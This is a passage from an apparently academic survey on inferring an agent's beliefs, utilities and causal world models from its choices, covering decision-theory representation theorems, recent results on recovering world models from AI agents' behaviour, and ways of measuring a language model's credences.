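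| If his wife died, Mr Smith would | His credence that she will die | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Become more cautious with money | 0.5 | Different things at different stakes |
| Prefer to have less money | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Stop caring about money | 0.5 | 0 |
| Get half as much from every pound | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Baccelli models the cautious husband by setting the utility of money to its square root if his wife dies and to the amount itself if she lives. The husband can bet on her death, which has a credence of 0.5, or on an event that has a credence of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. His preference reverses, which violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something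 is wrong. The husband who would prefer less money violates another axiom. But the last two husbands satisfy all the axioms, so their bets don't reveal that the inferred credences are wrong. Baccelli concludes that even when the axioms hold, the bets show only that certain events have a credence above zero. Ramsey's method has the same weakness.

Savage responded by counting "£50 and she is alive" and "£50 and she is dead" as different prizes. Baccelli objects that the theory would then require Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible bets, such as one that delivers "£50 and she is alive" if she dies.

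### Why new evidence does not break the tie

The observer could also watch how the agent bets after learning something. When agents state their conditional credences, the ratios can fix the whole function, but choices don't have the same effect. Suppose the agent learns E and conditionalizes. With Q in place of P, and the utilities adjusted as before, the expected utility of a bet is

sum over w in E of [Q(w)/Q(E)] × [P(w)/Q(w)] × u(w) = [P(E)/Q(E)] × (its expected utility under P, given E).

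The factor P(E)/Q(E) is positive and the same for every bet, so the agent ranks the bets in the same order under both descriptions. For example, let P give rain, cloud and sun credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let Q give them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. After the agent learns "rain or cloud", every bet is worth 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much under the Q description as under the P description. The agent's entire revision plan, as expressed in choices between bets, therefore fits every regular credence function.

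### Letting the agent change the odds

Karni separates an agent's beliefs from its wants by letting the agent influence what happens. In this theory, the agent may receive a signal, such as the result of a blood test. The agent then chooses an action, such as a diet, together with a bet on its future health, such as an insurance policy.

Suppose the agent thinks it has a 0.5 chance of staying healthy if it rests and a 0.8 chance if it exercises, and it values money equally in sickness and in health. Its bets in each case would also fit an agent that values money four times as much in health as in sickness and thinks its chance of staying healthy is 0.2 if it rests and 0.5 if it exercises.

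Comparisons between the two actions rule this out. Suppose the observer adds £8 to the prize for staying healthy when the agent rests. Adding £5 to the prize for staying healthy when it exercises has the same value, because 0.5 × 8 = 0.8 × 5. If the agent's credences were 0.2 and 0.5, adding only £3.20 would match the £8, because 0.2 × 8 = 0.5 × 3.2. This exchange rate doesn't depend on how unpleasant the agent finds exercise or how much it values health in itself.

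The method works only if the actions change the agent's credences about the outcomes enough that no rescaling preserves every comparison. Karni also assumes that signals affect the agent's beliefs but not its tastes, and that the cost of an action doesn't depend on the outcome. There must also be bets that leave the agent equally well off whatever happens, such as insurance that fully compensates for falling ill. An agent holding such a bet has no reason to change its ranking of the actions when it gets news about its health. The observer can identify these bets by the unchanged ranking, without assuming that equal sums of money are equally valuable in every state.

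But as Baccelli points out, Mr Smith can do nothing to affect whether his wife survives, so an observer needs another method to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

### Watching choices under better information

In *Bayesian Identification* (2019), the economist Jay Lu proposes a way to separate an agent's beliefs from its wants, using how often it makes each choice over many similar occasions. Lu proves that these frequencies identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if they are observed at two levels of the agent's information, one strictly better than the other.

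The rain example shows why. Each day the agent sees a forecast that the observer doesn't, and its bets vary with the forecast. The forecast is weak on some days and good on others. Half the forecasts of each kind favour rain and half favour dry weather. The table gives the credences that would explain the agent's bets under each of two assumptions about what money is worth to it.

| Assumption about money | After a weak forecast | Average | After a good forecast | Average |
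|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth the same in any weather | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Worth four times as much in dry weather | 0.727 or 0.857 | 0.792 | 0.5 or 0.941 | 0.721 |

A Bayesian's later credences average out to its starting credence, so the two averages in each row should match. They do if money is worth the same in any weather. Under the rival assumption, the agent would have to start with a credence of 0.792 on some days and 0.721 on others.

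This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the observer now knows how often each forecast occurs as well as what the agent chooses. An agent with credence 0.8 in rain and the rival utilities would expect the weak forecast to favour dry weather on only 44 per cent of days, but it does so on half of them. Like Augenblick and Rabin's test, the comparison therefore assumes that the agent's expectations match the true frequencies. If the observer knows how often each forecast occurs in each kind of weather, one level of information is enough.

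UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a possible use for Lu's method. A manager who rejects minority applicants may believe they are less qualified or may be biased against working with them. If the company starts testing applicants, the test results should change the manager's beliefs but not the bias, so hiring will respond differently in the two cases. Another of Lu's papers, *Random Choice and Private Information*, shows that an observer can tell when an agent has better information because its choices become more spread out. The main risk is that information may also change tastes. Wakker notes that theorists usually assume it does not, often without saying so, and that people sometimes violate this assumption.

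### Asking about something the agent has no stake in

The method in *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) needs much less data. In the main example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. But she would rather have money when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, so this figure may be wrong.

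Tsakas introduces a drug trial in which the husband has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The observer offers the wife bets on which he received, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Within each group, money has the same value to her whether he got the drug or not, so the bets reveal her conditional credences. Suppose these are 0.8 that he got the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he stays paralysed. If r is her credence that he will recover, then

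0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. Her credence that he got the placebo and will recover is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5 gives 0.10, her credence that he will recover if he got the placebo. This should also be what she would have thought without the trial. It implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Either figure predicts her insurance choices equally well, but they suggest very different answers about whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

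The method needs four assumptions. The wife must not care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he has recovered. She must think that the placebo has no effect on his chances, and she must accept the stated 50 per cent. Her credence that he got the drug must differ between the two cases, because otherwise the equation for r would have no unique solution. The observer can test only the last of these from her choices, and even that test assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment for its own sake. But it is much easier to believe that she is indifferent about a past treatment than that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers.

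An older method, used in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983), is to ask what the agent would prefer if it had different credences. In the rain example, the observer could tell the agent to suppose that rain has a probability of 0.5. If the agent would then swap £10 in dry weather for £10 in rain, money is worth the same to it in both. If it would want £40 in rain in return, money is worth four times as much to it in dry weather. Once the observer knows this, they can infer the agent's real credence from its real bets.

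Baccelli examines a later theorem by Karni and David Schmeidler that also requires the agent to compare prospects with different probabilities of rain. No real choice involves such a comparison, because an agent has only one credence in rain when it chooses. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Lu and Tsakas use only choices, but each needs assumptions that choices cannot confirm.

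Beliefs and utilities are easier to identify for some agents that do not maximise expected utility. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that choices can often identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities when an agent is unsure of the probabilities themselves. Suppose an agent considers two credences in rain, 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each bet by whichever gives it the lower expected utility. If we rescaled the utilities in rain and in dry weather, we would have to rescale the credences to compensate. The credences in rain and dry weather would still have to add up to 1 for both pairs, 0.4 and 0.6 as well as 0.6 and 0.4, which is possible only if the utilities stay the same.

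### Preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that doesn't separate states from prizes. The agent ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true. The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the average desirability of the worlds where A is true, weighted by the agent's credences given A. The theory doesn't require money to be worth the same in every state.

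But a ranking can still fit more than one probability function. For any numbers a, b, c and d that satisfy the conditions below, the following pair fits the same ranking as P and V:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d).

The conditions are that ad − bc is positive, that cV(A) + d is positive for every A with a credence above zero, and that cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a tautology. The last condition makes the new credences add up to 1.

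The agent has credence 0.5 that its key is in the desk, 0.3 that it is in the car and 0.2 that it is in the coat. Suppose the desirabilities of finding it in these places are 1, 0 and −2.5, perhaps because the coat is at a friend's house far away. Setting c to 0.2, a and d to 1, and b to 0 gives the following.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.833 |
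| Car | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Coat | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.1 | −5 |
| Desk or coat | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Car or coat | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |

Both pairs rank the propositions in the same order and make "car" exactly as desirable as "desk or coat". But under P the agent thinks the key is as likely as not to be in the desk, and under P′ it thinks the key is more likely than not to be there.

The credences can vary much less here than with bets. Two equally desirable propositions always keep the same ratio of credences, which is why "car" and "desk or coat" stay at 3 to 7. The tautology has desirability 0 in this example, so d must be 1, and only c affects the credences. If no proposition is better than "desk" or worse than "coat", c must lie between −1 and 0.4. The credence in the desk can then be anything between 0 and 0.7, but the credence in the car must be 0.3. These limits assume, as Bolker's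 theorem does, that the agent ranks endlessly divisible propositions, and a ranking of just a few propositions allows a wider range of credences.

The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit. A positive c would then make cV(A) + d negative for some bad enough proposition, and a negative c would do so for some good enough one, so c must be 0 and P′ equals P. With finitely many worlds, desirability always has limits, because one world must be the best and one the worst. The philosopher James Joyce suggested adding the agent's comparisons of likelihood to its preferences. In the example, one comparison is enough, because c must be 0 if the agent says the desk is exactly as likely as "car or coat". But an observer who relies on such comparisons is no longer inferring credences from preferences alone. Even the preferences may be hard to observe, since an agent can prefer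 its key to be in one place rather than another without being able to choose where it is.

### A different scale for belief

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, asks why we should describe the agent with a probability function at all. Zynda's rival measure, "believability", runs from 1 to 10. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defines it as

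b(A) = 9P(A) + 1.

To value a bet with this measure, the agent takes each outcome's utility, multiplies it by the believability of the event that produces it, and subtracts the utility once. It then adds up the results. Since (9P + 1)u − u = 9Pu, the total is nine times the expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices as it would by maximizing expected utility. But believability breaks the laws of probability. If the credence in rain is 0.5, "rain" and "dry" each have a believability of 5.5, but "rain or dry" has a believability of 10 rather than their sum, 11.

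Zynda concludes that preferences alone cannot show that an agent really has probabilistic credences. Anyone who attributes such credences to agents must either give up the claim that the numbers describe something real, treat only their qualitative features as real, or appeal to other considerations such as simplicity. Alan Hájek replies that probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, is about functions that satisfy the standard axioms, and the function b does not satisfy them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that Hájek assumes there is only one correct way to put numbers on a state of mind.

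The paper defends "structural realism", on which P and b describe the same credences in different notation. Ten times P also describes them, as does 10 to the power P, where the agent multiplies the values of mutually exclusive events instead of adding them. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, similarly compares describing minds to measuring temperature, where many scales represent the facts equally well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that even the range from 0 to 1 is a convention. On this view, the choice between P and b doesn't matter to an observer, who can convert one into the other. For example, the observer can calculate the conditional credence in H given E from b as (b(H and E) − 1)/(b(E) − 1).

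An agent with credence 0.5 in rain thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, while one with credence 0.8 thinks rain four times as likely as dry weather. Changing the scale cannot turn one opinion into the other, so structural realists count them as different states of mind. They treat attitudes to risk the same way. An agent whose measure of belief in an event is 0.5, but who squares this number when betting, will bet like an agent with a credence of 0.25, though for a different reason. Constructivists see no such difference, because they regard credences as just a way of describing a pattern in preferences. If two functions fit all of an agent's preferences, constructivists think no further fact could make one correct and the other wrong.

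### Is there a fact about which function is right?

David Lewis's interpretationism allows more evidence than preferences alone. In a 1974 essay, Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. The right answer makes the most sense of Karl as a rational person, with the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable after a life like his. Suppose the agent betting on rain has just read a forecast that gives a 50 per cent chance, and the agent has no reason to value money more in dry weather. Its credence is then 0.5. If the agent has read an 80 per cent forecast and sells umbrellas, its credence may be 0.8, even though its bets are the same.

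Lewis accepted that there might be no fact about which of two interpretations is right if both fit imperfectly. But he said that a proof that two could fit perfectly would only show that we had missed a constraint on interpretation. An interpretationist can therefore treat the tie between 0.5 and 0.8 as a sign that the observer needs to look beyond the bets. Choosing the most reasonable interpretation is less suitable for finding out whether an agent is reasonable. An agent might read the 50 per cent forecast, irrationally ignore it and have credence 0.8 anyway. An observer using this method might assign the agent credence 0.5 and miss the mistake.

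Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, propose treating credence as a primitive concept, not defined in terms of anything else. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences but still thinks some things more likely than others. No bet would reveal the monk's credences, and a theory that reduced credences to preferences would imply that he has none. On their view, there can be a fact about whether an agent's credence in rain is 0.5 or 0.8 even if nothing the agent does would reveal it. Bets still help us infer an agent's credences, but so do its evidence and what it says.

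Meacham and Weisberg (2011) also reject representation theorems as a foundation for decision theory. They argue that the theorems neither explain what credences are nor show that rational credences must be probabilities. Attempts to define credences with the theorems, they say, either describe people inaccurately or define something uninteresting. One difficulty is that people's preferences often violate the axioms. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, makes the related point that nothing in a representation theorem shows that the function it constructs matches the agent's degrees of belief. If that is right, finding two functions that fit all of an agent's choices shows the limits of choice as evidence, but not whether there is a fact about which function is the agent's.

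The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that we can still infer credences as the best explanation of an agent's preferences. This is sensible, but the explanation has to take account of more than the preferences. The husband would get half as much from every pound if his wife died, but the simplest explanation of his bets is that he values money the same either way and has credence 1/3 that she will die. Mrs Smith, who knows how he would take her death, could work out that his real credence is 0.5.

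## How much of an agent's world model does its behaviour reveal?

A world model is an agent's account of how its environment works, including what would happen if someone changed part of it. An agent's credences about how things are do not determine its world model. Suppose Nora and Otto have the same credences about whether there will be a storm and whether the needle of a barometer will be low. They could still disagree about whether pushing the needle down would make a storm more likely.

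| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Calm | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Nora and Otto give the same answer to every conditional query, including a credence of 0.6 in a storm given a low barometer needle. But Nora thinks the weather moves the needle, while Otto thinks the needle causes the weather. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, Nora's credence in a storm will stay at 0.3, while Otto's will rise to 0.6.

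A structural causal model can represent this difference. It uses a function to set each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved factors, which have their own probabilities. An intervention replaces the function for one variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pushing the needle down, for example, replaces the needle's function with the constant value "low". The storm depends on the needle in Otto's model but not in Nora's. The credence in a storm under this intervention, written P(storm | do(needle low)), is 0.3 for Nora and 0.6 for Otto, although P(storm | needle low) is 0.6 for both.

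Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a thermostat to explain why behaviour might reveal a causal model. If we wire the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to track what affects what.

### Finding the point where a choice switches

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose Nora and Otto each have to decide, without seeing the needle, whether to send a boat out. Sending it is worth 10 if the weather is calm and 0 if there is a storm, and keeping it in is worth 3 either way. The observer knows these utilities and tells each of them that someone will either push the needle down, with probability q, or cause a storm. Nobody can cause a storm, but the theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent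 would choose under every such change.

Let s be the agent's credence in a storm if someone pushes the needle down. Sending the boat has an expected utility of 10q(1 − s). The agent is indifferent when

10q(1 − s) = 3, so s = 1 − 3/(10q).

The observer varies q until the choice switches, and then solves for s. Pushing the needle up instead gives a second equation.

| Position of the needle | Nora switches at q = | Her credence in a storm | Otto switches at q = | His credence in a storm |
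|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed down | 0.429 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Pushed up | 0.429 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.1 |

Nora's switching point is the same in both rows, so she does not think the needle affects the weather. Otto's changes, so he does.

For larger problems, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the utility and work back to their causes. To find a variable's causes, the observer fixes all the other variables, then changes them one at a time and checks whether the variable's probability changes. In almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an agent's optimal choices determine the whole causal graph and the joint probability of every variable that affects the utility. This includes variables that matter only because the agent sees them before deciding, such as a barometer reading.

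The observer must know how the agent chooses under all mixtures of "local interventions", which change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or reversing a yes-or-no value. The agent must know which change is in force, its decision must not affect the environment, and no single decision can be best in all circumstances. The words "almost all" exclude coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoffs but never their average.

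An observer can recover an approximate causal model even if the agent's choices are imperfect. If the agent's expected utility is never more than δ below the best available, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after such changes to the environment. They tested the recovery procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Levine points out that the theorem allows the observer unlimited exact queries, and lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each showed only one sampled action.

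The observer also has to know the utilities. If keeping the boat in were worth 5.25 instead of 3, a switch at 0.75 would imply a credence of 0.3 in a storm, so the same switch could again fit different combinations of credence and utility.

### Goals that take many attempts

In that theorem, the agent's decision does not affect its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect it. The environment has finitely many states, and each action moves it from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The observer gives the agent goals and tries to recover these transition probabilities from its behaviour.

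Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a green button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The buttons only show which alternative the robot is attempting. If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so the robot should press green. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it should press red. An optimal robot switches at the median number of openings, which here is 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The robot would have switched at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range.

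The error bound depends on the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals in a row. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the robot has to press a button and then, ten times over, return to the closed door and get a particular result. Let n be the greatest depth the agent can handle, and let δ be its maximum failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

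|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, with δ at 0, the bound is 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. The bound is also 0.046 for an agent with a δ of 0.9, which achieves its goals only a tenth as often as possible, if it does so up to depth 2,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. These are absolute errors, so the observer may still estimate the probability of a very rare event as zero.

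Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent skilled only at immediate goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. To reach a goal in one step, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Repeated pushes turn a choice between two options into a measurement, as the fair coin did for Ivy and Max's outright beliefs.

One experiment used an agent trained on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals no matter how much training it had, so the theorem's bound did not apply. But the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

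The proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the result to agents that can't. Even perfect transition probabilities can leave causal questions unanswered. If the needle and the weather change in the same time step, the transition probabilities will usually fit either direction of causation, unless one of the agent's own actions moves the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling changes to the environment.

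### Two models behind the same prescriptions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer who has watched an agent in only one environment can predict what it will do in another. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to some structural causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision in the observed environment are correct.

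In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, and on unobserved features that divide patients into five equally common types. The AI might have either of two causal models.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works at the usual level (both models) | What works at level 1 (first model) | What works at level 1 (second model) |
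|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

In ordinary practice, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B whichever model it has. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1, the two models give different success rates. On the first model, A works for 20 per cent and B for 80 per cent, so an AI with that model will keep prescribing B. On the second, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so an AI with that model will switch to A. The observer could not work out which to expect from any record of the AI's earlier prescriptions and their results.

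The record still limits the AI's preference gap, which is how much better it expects one treatment to be than the other. Only types 1 and 4 usually have level 1, so the record shows what the treatments do at that level for 40 per cent of patients. B works for all of these patients, and A works for half. The AI could believe anything about the other 60 per cent. With blood pressure fixed at level 1, it must therefore think that B works for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and A for between 20 and 80 per cent. So the preference gap in favour of B is at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without the record, both limits would be −1.

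Theorem 1 of the paper gives the general condition. Suppose an intervention sets some variables to z, and the agent sees a context c, such as a patient's age. Write E(d) for the average utility of decision d when c and z occurred together in the familiar environment, J(d) for the probability that they did, and M(d) for the probability of z alone. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The observer can rule out a decision d\* exactly when there is some other decision d for which

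E(d)J(d) / [J(d) + 1 − M(d)] > [E(d\*)J(d\*) + 1 − M(d\*)] / [J(d\*) + 1 − M(d\*)].

The left side is the worst the agent could expect of d, and the right side is the best it could expect of d\*. With no context, J equals M and both denominators are 1. For the medical AI, the worst for B is 0.4 and the best for A is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. The observer can't rule out B either, because the worst for A is 0.2 and the best for B is 1.

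The condition is easier to meet when the intervention produces something that was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had level 1, and at that level B worked for 80 per cent of them and A for 40 per cent. B's chance of working would then be at least 0.72 and A's at most 0.46, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not prescribe A.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching a grounded agent in more environments can tighten the limits. But if the agent learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, not how, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision. The limits widen if the AI pursues a proxy for the outcome the observer measures. If the AI regards at least 90 per cent of measured successes as successes, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 become −0.64 and −0.82.

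### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether an agent believes its own decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as fair to one group if its members would have done equally well, on average, had they belonged to another. Suppose the agent's decisions give the members of one group an average utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its model could imply that the same people would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, a difference of between −0.7 and 0.3. Records of the other group don't help, because they concern different people. The range of possible differences always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

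An agent's behaviour does narrow down what it could believe about harm. Here, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better on the alternative. Suppose the observer knows only that B works for 60 per cent of patients and A for 40 per cent. B harms the patients for whom A would have worked and B does not. The 40 per cent for whom A works and the 40 per cent for whom B fails could be the same people or entirely different people, so the agent could believe that B harms anywhere from none to 40 per cent of patients.

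### Why these results are compatible

The observer of the medical AI never sees it choose a treatment for patients whose blood pressure someone has fixed. An observer who could make that change would see at once whether the AI preferred A or B. In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the observer can make every such change and every mixture of them, and knows exactly how the utility depends on the decision and the environment, whereas the observer of the medical AI has to infer part of this. In the theorem about general agents, the observer can set a long series of goals but cannot alter the environment.

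Conditional queries left a similar gap when none of them connected "indoors" with "outdoors". *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) says more generally that a claim of identifiability has to specify which part of the model it covers and what data the observer has.

Questions about fairness and harm can remain open even if the observer may choose any intervention. Interventions can show how often treatments A and B work, but nobody can test each treatment alone on the same patient in the same circumstances.

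### Would the observer discover a confident mistake?

Otto wrongly believes that the barometer's needle affects the weather. Suppose the observer tells him that someone will either push the needle down, with probability 0.7, or cause a storm. Otto keeps the boat in, for a utility of 3, although sending it out would have had an expected utility of 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. He therefore fails Richens and Everitt's requirement of near-optimal choices, so their theorem does not apply to him.

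The observer still correctly calculates that Otto's credence in a storm if someone pushes the needle down is 0.6. But treating an agent's switching points as evidence about what it believes requires knowing that the agent follows its own model. The theorem assumes instead that the observer knows the agent chooses well. This makes the switching points evidence about the weather, so the recovered model has to be close to the truth.

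Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the real environment, not the agent's subjective model. Their competence requirement leaves less room for mistakes as the goals get deeper. Suppose the robot believes that a push opens the door with probability 0.9, and the true probability is 0.7. With ten pushes, it switches from trying for more than k openings to trying for at most k when k reaches nine. When k is 8, it therefore tries for more than eight openings, which has a 0.15 chance of success, while trying for at most eight has a 0.85 chance. This mistake is compatible with a failure rate δ of 0.83, for which the error bound is a loose 0.35. With 100 pushes and k at 89, the robot tries for at least 90 openings, and its chance of success is less than one in 100,000. A robot that did well on goals of that length could not be so wrong about the door.

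To recover the mistakes in an agent's model, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent is consistent rather than competent, meaning that its plans are nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound. They note that this requires weaker assumptions about rationality than Savage's theorem, because the agent doesn't have to rank all its options. But the observer has to assume that the agent has a model and plans with it. Consistency is also harder to test than competence, which an observer who knows the environment can test by counting successes. The observer can still check, for example, whether a robot that switches at nine openings in ten pushes also switches at about 90 in 100.

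Bellot and colleagues assume grounding, which rules out mistakes about the familiar environment but allows them about new ones. In one calculation, they let the medical AI's probabilities for the familiar environment differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability functions. The limits on its preference gap then widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

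An observer can't assume that experience will correct an agent's mistaken causal beliefs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes an example by the economist Ran Spiegler, called the Dieter's Dilemma. A disease causes a harmless symptom, but a woman thinks the symptom causes the disease. She can take a supplement that only hides the symptom. If she never takes it, she sees the symptom and the disease occur together and concludes that the supplement would protect her. If she always takes it, the connection disappears from her data and she concludes that the supplement is useless. She may settle on taking it some of the time, at a rate that seems justified by the data it produces. The example assumes that she never questions the direction of causation. An observer who assumed she had learned to choose well would wrongly conclude that the supplement sometimes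 helps.

### Causal beliefs from preferences over interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) try to recover what an agent believes about causes, without assuming that the agent is right. They start from the agent's preferences over interventions, such as "push the needle down", and over conditional plans of the form "if this is the situation, do A, otherwise do B". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility with a causal model, a probability function over the factors outside the model, and a utility for each complete outcome. One axiom is a form of cancellation, like the condition that guarantees that some probability function represents an agent's comparisons of likelihood. Others correspond to standard principles about what would have happened if things had been different.

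Their test for a causal belief uses indifference. Take a situation in which the needle is high and the weather is calm. The observer offers Otto two interventions in that situation:

- push the needle down
- push the needle down and cause a storm

If Otto is certain that a low needle brings a storm, he will be indifferent, because he expects the same outcome from both options. If Nora would rather avoid a storm, she will prefer just to push the needle down. The test reveals Otto's belief even though that belief is false. It would not work with someone who didn't care about the weather, because they would be indifferent whatever they thought about barometers.

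In *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021), the observer varies the data the agent sees instead of the interventions on offer. The agent interprets every data set through the same causal graph, and the observer studies how the agent's choices change with the data.

Halpern and Piermont characterise when an agent's preferences determine a unique causal model. Even when they do, those preferences need not determine the agent's credences. In this framework, the utility of an outcome can depend on the outside factors as well as on everything the agent can change, so different credences can fit the same preferences if the utilities are adjusted to compensate, as with bets on rain. An observer might therefore establish that Otto thinks the needle controls the weather without finding out how likely he thinks the needle is to be low.

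## Which outputs of a language model could express a credence?

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. The many probabilities an observer can get this way are about which text comes next, whereas a credence is about whether something is true.

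Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways in which researchers nevertheless try to measure a model's credences, and decision theory suggests a fourth. To find a model's credence that a key is in the desk, an observer could use:

- the probability of "yes" as the next token after the question "Is the key in the desk?"
- the share of "yes" answers when the observer asks the question many times
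- the number the model states when the observer asks how likely it is
- the odds at which the model will bet on the desk, or take some other action that depends on where the key is

The first two agree in the long run if the answer is a single token and the program samples directly from the model's distribution. Users can change how it samples, though. The model first computes a score x for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

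probability of token k = exp(xₖ/T) / (the sum of exp(xᵢ/T) over all tokens i).

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, it will answer "yes" 69 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 per cent of the time at 2. Another setting limits the choice to the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this model always answers "yes". Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and excluding no tokens. An observer who knows the temperature can also correct for it, because the temperature only divides the log-odds.

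The frequency of an answer across runs can also differ from its next-token probability when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning might lead to "yes" in 60 runs out of 100 and to "no" in the other 40, and the answer it leads to might have a probability close to 1 each time. The frequency of "yes" is then 0.6, but its next-token probability is close to 1 in 60 of the runs and close to 0 in the rest.

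### One question, several numbers

Suppose a model reads that Sam's key was in the desk on 60 of the last 100 mornings and in the car on the other 40. An observer might get these results for the desk.

| What the observer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Looks up the probability of "desk" after "This morning Sam found the key in the" | 0.35 |
| Asks "Is the key in the desk or the car?" and looks up the probability of "desk" | 0.9 |
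| Asks the same question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 | "Desk" 99 times |
| Asks how likely it is that the key is in the desk | 0.6 |
| Offers a ticket worth £1 if the key is in the desk | Pays up to 50 pence |

Each result could have a sensible explanation. People seldom write about finding a key in its usual place, so ordinary text may mention the car more often. The lower temperature makes the best single guess, the desk, more frequent. The stated number comes from the record. A model trained to discourage gambling might accept a bet only on favourable terms.

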